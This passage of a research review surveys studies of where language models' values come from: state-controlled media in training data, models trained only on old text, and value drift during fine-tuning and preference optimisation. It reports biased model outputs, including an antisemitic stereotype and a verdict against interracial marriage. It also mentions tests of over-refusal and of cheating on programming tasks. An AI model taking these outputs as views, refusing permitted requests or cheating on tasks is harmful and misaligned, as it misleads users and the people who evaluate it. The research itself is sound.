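It is harder to rule out that people in these countries really do think better of their governments. News organisations that compete for readers may also publish more bad news, which would make text from free countries more critical even if no state influenced the media elsewhere. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their six results has other possible explanations, some harmless, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together.

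That is reasonable for China, where they found the text in training data and traces of it in commercial models, and showed that adding it changes a model's answers. For the other 37 countries, they found only the difference in answers. Even for China, nobody outside the companies can check how much of the difference between Chinese and English answers comes from scripted news, from ordinary Chinese writing and from post-training.

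A smaller test in the paper's supplement suggests that governments can influence models without any propaganda. The team asked three models, in the main language of each of 59 countries, at what age children should receive particular vaccines. The models gave the age in the American schedule 65% to 78% of the time. Many countries use the same ages as the United States, but even where a country's recommendation differed, the models gave the American age at least half the time. They were more likely to give the local schedule when most speakers of the language lived in that country. A health ministry that publishes the same schedule everywhere in such a language can therefore influence models much as a propaganda department can, although the models learn a fact rather than a view.

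### Newer models and other countries' media

The commercial models in the main studies are now old. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the 37-country study with the newest models available when the paper came out in May 2026. The main results held, so the difference between languages wasn't limited to early chatbots. But the same team ran the new tests with much the same methods, and didn't run a new training experiment.

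The study also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. However, Chinese developers also add political restrictions, so the difference can't be attributed to training text alone.

In October 2026, Li, Haider and colleagues (*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open training datasets, for pages from the websites of state-owned or state-funded media worldwide. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Some of the outlets were public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, so the team recorded separately which outlets a government controls.

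| Language | State media as a share of all pages | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media made up only 0.2% of Chinese pages, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different datasets and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages from the outlets' own websites, while the earlier study counted any page with matching passages, and most of those pages were on other sites. Counting websites therefore probably underestimates how far official wording has spread, at least in Chinese.

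State media never made up more than about 0.6% of English pages, but controlled outlets' share of those state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise, from late 2024, happened mainly because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages for such datasets. Part of the increase also comes from the team applying each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, when the parent agency of Voice of America, one of the largest sources, had only just been reclassified as controlled. With the 2022 classification, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

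If models take on the views in their training text, a change like this could shift their answers even though no population has changed its mind. Li and colleagues, however, gave their articles to finished models as reference material instead of training a model on them. They then asked which country disputed territories such as Crimea belong to. Articles from a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims, and its English-language articles, written for foreigners, had the strongest effect. Compared with answers given without any articles, the models' English answers agreed less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and more in only two. A model can therefore repeat a government's position from an article it is given, without having learned that position in training.

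Some developers already try to remove state influence from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. The paper argues that removing state outlets isn't enough, because Russian law also restricts what everyone else can publish. For example, most Russian-language text online about gay rights expresses the view that the state allows, whatever Russians themselves think. The developers therefore filtered Russian text by topic as well.

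## Models trained only on old text

The Chinese articles that Waight and colleagues added to Llama 2 were a tiny part of its training data. A more drastic test is to train a model from scratch on text from another era, whose writers took for granted views on race, women and empire that few people would now defend in print. If default inheritance is right, such a model should express those views. Researchers can also fine-tune a modern model to respond more as if it came from an earlier century, in one case using only old names for birds, but that model has already learned from modern text.

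### talkie-1930 and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, the largest model of this kind that its developers knew of. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The developers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

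They also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but trained it on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Comparing the two models is close to the ideal test of default inheritance.

On standard tests, talkie did worse on average than its twin. Removing questions about things nobody in 1930 could have known roughly halved the gap. The two models scored about the same on language understanding and work with numbers.

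Levine and colleagues suspect that differences in subject matter and badly scanned pages explain much of the remaining gap. The software that turned the printed pages into text made many mistakes. In a separate experiment, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. So talkie's lower scores don't show that the ideas of 1930 are worse material for learning to reason.

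The developers also gave a series of old-text models examples of Python, a programming language invented decades after 1930, and asked them to write new programs. The models solved a few problems, all with one-line programs or small edits to the examples. In one case, talkie took a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on the web, which contains plenty of code, did far better.

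Levine and colleagues don't report comparing the two models' attitudes. They write that talkie "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on", but only to warn users that it may offend them. Researchers could make the comparison fairly easily by having both models complete the same sentences. Both are available as base models on talkie-lm, the developers' download page, so chat training wouldn't affect the results. Even then, the training texts would differ in genre as well as era, and people write differently about marriage in a novel than on a web forum.

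### A model from 1913

In June 2026, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues introduced TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's libraries. They compared it with other models on school science questions (ARC-Easy) and on choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag). Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

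| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Part of the gap arises because the tests are written in modern English. When Claude rewrote about 2,000 HellaSwag questions in an old-fashioned style, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. The supply of old text also limits how capable these models can become, though Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

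Luo and colleagues didn't measure TypewriterLM's social values. They note that values from after 1913 might have leaked into the training text and would be hard to detect. Leaked facts are easier to find. One answer showed knowledge of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the team traced to a series that began before 1913. The library dated the series by its first year, so later volumes got through the filter. Such volumes would also bring in the attitudes of their time. The team found few leaks of this kind, but facts about Roosevelt's New Deal and the division of Germany after the Second World War also leaked into talkie.

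### Antisemitism in the Polish models

Models trained on old Polish text show some evidence of old prejudices. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words published between 1800 and 1918. The largest model convincingly lacks knowledge of later history. When prompted for the year Poland joined the European Union, it gave 1669 and treated the union as one between royal houses.

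Kocur gave the two larger models the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". (Galicia was an Austrian province, now divided between Poland and Ukraine.) The middle model, with 107 million parameters, went on to describe a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stereotype common in writing hostile to Jews at the time. The largest produced what looks like a demographic report, with invented figures that contradict each other.

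These are single samples from each model, and the prompt raises the subject in the language of the period's antisemites. These samples show that the models can produce such text, but not how often they do.

Kocur also had the largest model continue passages that named no national, ethnic or religious group. Of the 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.4%) mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these, in random order, and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, a little over 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced. With only three cases, this estimate is very uncertain. The upper end of the 95% interval for the share of mentions that were prejudiced is seven times the lower end.

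Five modern language models disagreed when they judged 301 continuations that an earlier version of the screen had picked out. The share they called prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%. Modern web text also contains antisemitism, and Kocur reports no such screen for a modern Polish model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the prejudice is due to the age of the text.

### Predicting the 1930 model's moral verdicts

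The closest thing to a measurement of talkie's moral views comes from a September 2026 experiment that was mainly about people. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to talkie would change people's views of how moral the past was. It assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to chat briefly with either talkie or GPT-5.5. Each person then predicted how that model would complete four sentences with a verdict and a reason. One sentence was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household.

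The researchers drew their sentences from about 420 candidate survey questions, many from old Gallup polls, and a shortlist of 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. They kept questions that made sense both in 1930 and today, asked for a moral judgement instead of a fact, and could be turned into a sentence without moral words such as "wrong". From the remaining 41, they chose eight Gallup questions and four from the General Social Survey, on topics including contraception, spanking, interracial marriage and women in high political office.

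talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on 10 of the 12. talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". This is awkward for Heylighen's claim that language models tend to give answers that are normatively good.

Ten out of 12 is not a general rate of disagreement, because the shortlist from the General Social Survey favoured questions on which American opinion had changed most. Yakura and colleagues describe the final 12 as a sample of contested positions. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to choose a side, because in 94 of 300 trial answers it commented on the question instead of taking a position. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size and training as well as in the age of its text, and the researchers acknowledge that the twin would have been a closer comparison.

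They also checked talkie's verdicts against the majority view in the oldest available polls. The two agreed on five of the eight Gallup questions, while coin tosses would match four on average. The polls date from the 1930s to the 1960s, so a mismatch may only mean that opinion had changed since talkie's training text was written. Still, five matches out of eight is very little evidence that talkie's verdicts reflect what the public thought in 1930.

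People could predict both models well. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant they had the right side, they averaged 4.27 for talkie and 4.43 for GPT-5.5. These scores are generous because people had up to three attempts at each sentence, with feedback, and only the best one counted. Before the session, people rated how much their predecessors of 100 years ago valued being kind and honest at about 5.5 out of 7. Afterwards, the rating was 4.66 in the talkie group and 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Talkie's answers therefore sounded bad enough to lower people's opinion of the past, whether or not those answers were typical of it.

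### Whose views old text contains

The surviving print of 1930 is a poor guide to what most people thought then. Many people never published anything, and libraries kept and scanned only some of what others published. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) criticise the model talkie on these grounds. According to the summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), they object that white, male, elite voices dominate the training text, and that the model's bigoted output is then presented as historical truth.

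The Polish collection shows how narrow the selection can be. The digital library of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków supplied almost 79% of the text. About 94% of the scanned documents are issues of periodicals, and 62% were published in Austria-Hungary, although much of Poland was then under Russian or German rule.

This is a serious problem for a historian who wants to use the model to learn what people in the past thought, but a smaller one for default inheritance, which doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A better check than a Gallup poll would be to compare talkie's answers about, say, working wives with the views expressed in a random sample of its training text.

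talkie's post-training is a bigger problem. The first stage used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, which tend to describe how people ought to behave. Next, the developers used preference optimisation with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, which raised Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues accept that this makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. A smaller version came out of training answering in bulleted lists.

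Claude rated only how well talkie followed instructions, but a judge with modern values may still prefer answers it finds morally decent. If so, the chat version would be less old-fashioned than the base model, and its verdict on interracial marriage would be left over from pretraining. Running the same test on the base model would show whether this happened. The paper by Yakura and colleagues doesn't make clear which version gave the verdicts, because one appendix calls the model instruction-tuned and another says it had no instruction tuning.

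Luo and colleagues took more care to keep modern influence out of TypewriterLM's answers. They accepted an example answer only if every word in it, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", came from a passage published before 1913. Claude still wrote the questions for one of their two training sets, and people then reviewed them.

### Modern models asked to imitate the past

Modern models have also learned from old books, among much else. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested how well models can write as someone from a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930. They drew 866 questions from 187 texts and used the real passages as the standard for judging answers. One question asks how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would have described the British politician Thomas Macaulay's part in bringing Western education to India. The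 historian credited Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

For some models, the team measured the probability each model assigned to the real answer compared with the wrong ones. This measure allows a direct comparison of talkie with its twin. On questions that call for a short passage in a given voice, the base version of talkie favoured the real answer 24.9% of the time and the twin 13.6%. On questions that call for filling a gap in a text, the figures were 39.5% and 18.2%. But the real answers are written in old-fashioned English, and a model trained on the web assigns that a low probability whatever opinion it expresses, so these figures can't be read as a difference in values.

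The order reversed when the models had to write their own answers. On writing in a given voice, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and talkie's chat version only 32.9. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26.0. Real passages from the period average 90 on the same scale. Claude models judged the content of the answers. The best modern models therefore know a good deal about how people in the past argued, and can use that knowledge better than a model that has learned from little else. They don't argue that way unless asked, so they know the old values but don't have them as a default.

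Modern models also tend to caricature the past. Underwood and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra could usually match a target date to within about four years, but that modern models exaggerate whatever is furthest from present-day norms. Their characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become excessively pious. A modern model playing a Victorian may therefore sound more prejudiced than the Victorians' own writing, which makes it a poor substitute for a model like talkie when testing whether models take on values from their training text.

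## How instruction tuning changes a model's stances

Claude helped turn talkie from a base model into a chatbot, and may have changed talkie's views in doing so. Researchers can measure such changes by saving copies of a model during post-training and asking each copy the same questions. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this with four open models in *Value Drifts* (2025), published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

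### Scoring a stance

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote to chatbots. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts as questions, kept 11 topics on which people disagree, such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, and removed purely factual questions. They then drew 50 questions per topic, 550 in all, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

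Each copy of a model answers each question five times. GPT-4o reads every answer and gives the probability that it supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. Averaging over all the answers on a topic produces three numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.3 for support, 0.5 for neutral and 0.2 for oppose. Two measures describe how these numbers change:

drift magnitude = probability of a stance at the end of a training stage − its probability at the start

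drift time = steps until the stance comes close to its highest or lowest point / all steps in the stage

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that point. If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift magnitude is 0.15. If support gets close to its peak after 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift time is 0.1.

GPT-4o seems to label the answers reliably. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with its labels on 92%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label to 93% of 25,000 answers. But the neutral category includes both answers that carefully weigh two sides and answers that avoid the question.

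### Two sets of examples, two sets of stances

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, in two sizes each, on one of two public datasets. They used about 256,000 training examples from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. They used about 47,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 examples written by people. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

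Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat quickly raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, or roughly 540 training steps, but the change may have been even faster because the team saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The other models and topics showed the same general pattern.

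These stances match those in the training examples. Among the examples that resembled the team's questions, 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. The team also examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals. Much of the model's new neutrality therefore probably came from GPT-3.5's refusals to comment, which nobody had intended to teach it.

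This result supports default inheritance, as long as "training text" includes the examples used for fine-tuning. WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca and covers different subjects, which complicates the comparison. But size alone doesn't explain why the models moved towards the stances in their own datasets.

The result also counts against the idea that values and abilities are entangled in the weights. The models' stances changed considerably, but Bhatia and colleagues report no fall in scores on four standard benchmarks of factual knowledge, science and common sense (MMLU, HellaSwag, GPQA and PIQA). This is a fairly mild test, though, because none of the benchmarks covers coding, and a model can learn to decline a question about immigration without losing what it had learned about the subject.

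Supervised fine-tuning also seems to matter a lot in much larger models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update from 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only supervised fine-tuning to pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On most safety tests, the resulting models behaved much like the released versions. The tests included measures of how often a model refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones or cheated on a programming task. They didn't cover cultural values, and the team warns against assuming that other developers' models work the same way.

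### Why preference pairs often change little

Bhatia and colleagues then trained their fine-tuned models with preference optimisation on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. They used three methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic version with a reward model; DPO; and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO that doesn't compare the model with an earlier copy of itself.

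Preference optimization mostly left the stances where fine-tuning had put them. With UltraFeedback, support for immigration rose by 0.11 under PPO, 0.02 under DPO and 0.18 under SimPO. The paper calls such changes minimal, which somewhat understates the SimPO results. The 0.18 rise is larger than the 0.15 the paper counts as an effect of training on Alpaca, and SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27.

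The proposed explanation is that these methods learn from the contrast between two answers. If both answers take the same stance, the contrast can only teach the model something else, such as a preferred length or tone. To check this, the team compared the stance probabilities of the two answers in each pair:

gap = √((s₁ − s₂)² + (n₁ − n₂)² + (o₁ − o₂)²)

Here s, n and o are the probabilities that an answer is supportive, neutral or opposed. If one answer scores 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the other scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the gap is √0.02, or about 0.14. A fully supportive answer and a fully opposed one have a gap of √2, or about 1.41. In both datasets, the gap was very small for most pairs.

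The team then made pairs with a much wider gap. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote one supportive and one opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one set of runs the supportive answer counted as the better one, and in the other set the opposed answer did. These are the changes in the favoured stance for the smaller Llama model, which had already learned from WildChat:

| Method | Immigration, support favoured | Immigration, opposition favoured | Abortion, support favoured | Abortion, opposition favoured |
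|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

DPO could therefore shift the model's stances far in either direction. On abortion, the model was nearly always neutral before DPO and nearly always took the favoured side afterwards.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences to the methods themselves. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. SimPO largely stops adjusting the model once the better answer is ahead by a set margin. But the DPO runs also used a learning rate 20 times as high as the others, so each step could change the weights more. Some of DPO's advantage may come from the higher learning rate.

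PPO's effect wasn't always this weak. In the model trained on Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37. That number may be wrong, because the paper prints identical drift magnitudes on every topic for the Alpaca-trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3, and at least one set must be a mistake.

Preference data from a real developer can carry a stronger signal than UltraFeedback did here. *Where do LLM values come from*, a 2026 study from the research training programme MATS, followed Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with a public copy from every stage of training. The researchers gave each copy 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other, then ranked 265 values by how often the model's replies favoured them. The ranking changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and during DPO, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers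 that passed an automatic check.

Fine-tuning made Olmo more cautious, and DPO then reversed much of this change. Refusals again strongly affected the results. In many of the leading models the study examined, a value's rank depended strongly on how often expressing it meant refusing the request. New queries written to provoke fewer refusals weakened this link but didn't remove it, and values that call for caution still tended to rise and fall together.

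### Helpfulness and compassion for animals

Post-training can also weaken a value that developers added on purpose. *Helpfulness Hurts* started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic texts. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of either coding or general helpfulness, the latter from the Dolly dataset. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to questions about animals. In one question, a farmer in Australia considers culling wild horses that have taken over the pasture. The helpfulness-trained model discussed costs and permits and scored 0%. The coding-trained model also recommended culling as perhaps the most effective option, but it mentioned humane methods and alternatives and scored 100%.

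| Later fine-tuning | 30 questions in English | 84 questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Helpfulness | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 48.6% |

All the fine-tuning examples were in English, but the effect carried over to other languages. The coding-trained model scored higher than the helpfulness-trained model in every language with at least three questions. In Hebrew, for example, the scores were 55.6% and 7.8%. Each of these languages had only three to ten questions, so the result for any one language is very uncertain.

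Training on coding didn't preserve compassion under every training method. When the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning, the score in English fell to 30.3% after training on coding and 15.4% after training on helpfulness. They used a different reward model for each, so the gap may not come from the subject alone.

The paper suggests that helpfulness training interferes with compassion because both involve judgements and advice, while coding uses largely separate parts of the model. It didn't examine the model's internals to test this. General damage to the model is a simpler explanation for at least part of the loss of compassion. On control questions in the same test, the score fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training but rose to 78% after coding training. Two of 20 sampled answers from the helpfulness-trained model were also partly gibberish, and Dolly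 has known quality problems. A comparison with training on mathematics or random web text would have helped distinguish the loss of a value from the loss of ability.

The paper's broader claim about moral reasoning has weaker support. On the same 67 English questions about moral uncertainty, the coding-trained model scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness-trained model in one run but only 2.8 points higher in another. On questions in Hindi it scored 5.3 points lower, partly because it replied in Hindi more often (60% of the time, versus 23%) and both models wrote worse answers in Hindi than in English.

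### An earlier test across languages

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, had already studied how training in one language changes a model's values in another. They used mT5, a small, early multilingual model that can't hold a conversation, and trained it on the Bible, the Quran, Wikipedia or news articles, mostly in Farsi, Hindi, Korean and Russian. They then tested it in 13 languages with 237 of the fill-in-the-gap questions that Arora and colleagues had made from the World Values Survey.

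Training on only 2,000 sentences changed between 7% and 35% of the answers when the text came from Wikipedia or news, and between 9% and 43% when it came from religious texts. But the same answers tended to change whichever language the training text was in. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. The three researchers conclude that the meaning of the text may not be the main reason for the changes.

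Many of mT5's answers were probably near-ties that almost any training could change. After training on 10,000 sentences from the Bible, the model kept only 48% of its answers in one of the test languages, about what chance would give with two options. The training also used mT5's original task of filling in missing text, so it was closer to extra pretraining than to instruction tuning. Bhatia and colleagues' results are better evidence that the content of the training matters, because their models moved towards stances that were measurably common in the training examples.

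### Less culture in later training data

If a small set of examples can set a model's stances, it matters how much of the world those examples cover. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, had a language model label 5.6 million pieces of training data for cultural content. They counted social norms and opinions, but also food, holidays and the names of people and places. These are the shares for one popular dataset from each stage:

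| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci | 12% |
| Preference optimisation | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Reasoning training | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Much of the drop in cultural content comes from the choice of subjects. About 42% of the Dolci examples were mathematics, and few of those had any cultural content. But the share of examples with cultural content also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it was 88% in CulturaX, 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

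The percentages are rough. The labels cover whole documents from CulturaX but only the prompts from the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention a holiday or a city. People who checked the labels also often disagreed about what counted as cultural. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to less than 1%.

Post-training data doesn't have to be like this either. The share was 68% in the Aya Dataset, whose prompts and answers came from an international community of volunteers. But selecting only the cultural examples from an ordinary dataset didn't work well. When Sahu and colleagues tried this with a small multilingual model, fine-tuning raised its score on a test of social norms by only 0.2 points and lowered its mathematics score by 5. Labelling the examples worked better. A model trained on the full dataset with labels such as culture, subject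 and place scored 8 points higher on the norms test than one trained without the labels, and no lower in mathematics.

Cohere's blog post about *The Culture Funnel* (2026) warns that models may become better at abstract problems while losing cultural understanding. The data alone can't show that this happens, because Sahu and colleagues counted what the training data contained and didn't measure what the models forgot. They say they don't know how much cultural knowledge from pretraining survives. Training on thousands of mathematics problems might not change a model's views on marriage, much as fine-tuning on code left compassion for animals intact. A shortage of cultural examples could also give the few that remain more influence over the model's default answers.

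### What this leaves open about pretraining

Bhatia and colleagues chose not to study pretraining. The stances of Llama 3 and Qwen3 shifted in similar directions when the models were trained on the same examples, which suggests that the examples can outweigh differences between base models. But the base models may not have differed much, since both had probably learned from much of the same web text.

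A base model's stance is also hard to determine. The team added the word "Response:" to their prompts to get base models to answer, so some of the measured drift may come from the model learning how to answer rather than from a change in its stance. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) covers five post-training paths but doesn't score the base models.

GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in WildChat, and its reluctance to discuss immigration came from its own training. The experiment shows that this reluctance can pass to another model, but not whether GPT-3.5 acquired it from web text or from OpenAI's later training. Google DeepMind's result has a similar limit, since the team attributes it to pretraining and fine-tuning together.

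To separate the two stages, researchers could give the same post-training to models that had learned different values in pretraining. Waight and colleagues came close to this with three versions of Llama 2, which still gave different answers about China after identical post-training, though that training didn't deal with Chinese politics. Perhaps fine-tuning replaces inherited views only on the subjects it covers. The loss of compassion after helpfulness training doesn't fit this neatly, unless it came mostly from general damage to the model. A stronger test would be to fine-tune the base versions of talkie and its modern twin on the same examples, including some about marriage and work, and see which of their differences remain.

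## Training on opinions mixed in known proportions

Comparing WildChat and Alpaca can't show how the share of an opinion in the training data affects a model's answers, because the two datasets differ in size and subject as well as in stance. Keeping the questions fixed and changing only the answers is a cleaner test. Yang Liu and colleagues did this with American survey questions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, published in October 2026. The design also helps test whether values and abilities are entangled, because a model trained on Republican answers and one trained on Democratic answers get the same questions the same number of times.

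### Two groups, eleven mixtures

The questions came from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept questions with two to five ordered options where the groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. This gave 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained the models on half of each set (the covered questions) and used the other half (the uncovered questions) only for testing.

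The groups are less opposed than this selection suggests. On many questions, their answers had similar distributions and only the most common answer differed. A "Democratic answer" here means the option that Democrats chose most often, even if many of them chose another.

Each covered question became 25 training examples, with five paraphrases and 20 versions that replaced some words with synonyms. One of the synonym versions reads "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views." This made 2,500 examples for party. The team varied the share of examples with group 1's answer from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and gave the rest group 2's answer.

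They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Besides SFT and DPO, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model gives several answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely. An answer scored well if it matched the group drawn for that prompt. With a 70% mixture, group 1 was drawn 70% of the time.

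The five training sequences were SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used an even mixture, so that the last stage started from a model with little preference for either group. The team couldn't determine the base models' preferences, because the models chose whichever option came first at least 94.9% of the time.

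### How far the models exaggerated the majority

Two scores describe the result:

agreement = answers matching group 1 / answers matching either group

amplification = agreement − share of training examples with group 1's answer

Suppose 70% of the training examples give group 1's answer. On 200 questions, the trained model matches group 1 on 170, group 2 on 20 and neither on 10. Its agreement score is 170/190 = 0.89, and its amplification is 0.89 − 0.70 = 0.19. When group 1 is in the minority, the sign is reversed, so a positive number always means the model exaggerated the majority's share.

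Liu and colleagues averaged amplification over the eight mixtures with both a majority and a minority. A model that always sided with the majority would score 0.4 on a 60–40 mixture but only 0.1 on a 90–10 mixture, and 0.25 on average. These are the averages over all three models and all three pairs of groups:

| Training sequence | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
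| SFT, DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.13 | −0.09 |

On covered questions, SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO both moved models well over half of the way to always siding with the majority. Amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, sequence and pair of groups.

Training still affected answers to the uncovered questions, even though the numbers for them are negative. Agreement with group 1 rose with its share of the examples, but by less than the share did. The preference spread least for education, perhaps because it is hard to predict a graduate's view on one subject from their view on another.

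The exaggeration on covered questions persisted when the team trained all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, and when they started from instruction-tuned models. Under SFT, it also persisted when they mixed in five times as many ordinary knowledge questions as opinion questions. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) had already found that partisan examples could shift a model's leaning when they made up only 2% of its training data.

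### Is it only the scoring?

A model can seem to exaggerate a majority just because the researchers record only its most likely answer. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) illustrate this with photos of women in healthcare. Two-thirds of the women are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the photos shows which are which. A program that picks the most likely label will call all of them nurses, while one that draws labels at random in proportion to their probabilities will call about two-thirds of them nurses, as in the training data.

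The same thing could happen here. A model that learned a 70–30 mixture perfectly would give group 1's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. Its most likely answer would always be group 1's, so its agreement score would be 1 and its amplification would be 0.3, even though it had not exaggerated group 1's share.

Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the probabilities of all the options. They measured how far a model's spread of answers was from each group's spread in the survey, and calculated:

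agreement = 1/2 + (distance from group 2 − distance from group 1) / (2 × distance between the groups)

Amplification on covered questions was lower for all five sequences, and fell most for SFT alone, but it didn't disappear.

This check doesn't fully answer the objection, because it compares the model with the survey respondents rather than with the mixture it learned from. Suppose 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans answer yes to a question, and a model trained on a 70–30 mixture says yes with probability 0.7. That is 0.15 from the Democrats' rate and 0.25 from the Republicans', and the two groups' rates are 0.10 apart. The model's score is 1/2 + 0.10/0.20 = 1, so a model that copied its training data perfectly again counts as completely Democratic. The groups were this close on many questions, so the problem could be large.

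The models' confidence is better evidence. The paper measures it on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when the model is certain. After training on an even mixture, a faithful model would split its probability between the two groups' answers, giving a confidence of 0 on a question with two options and 0.57 on one with five. Models trained with SFT alone were below 0.25, which fits a faithful split. The three training sequences that included DPO reached about 0.7, nearly 0.8 and over 0.9, which are too high for a faithful split. Much of the apparent exaggeration after SFT may therefore come from the scoring, but DPO does make models commit to one side.

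### Why DPO turns a majority into near-certainty

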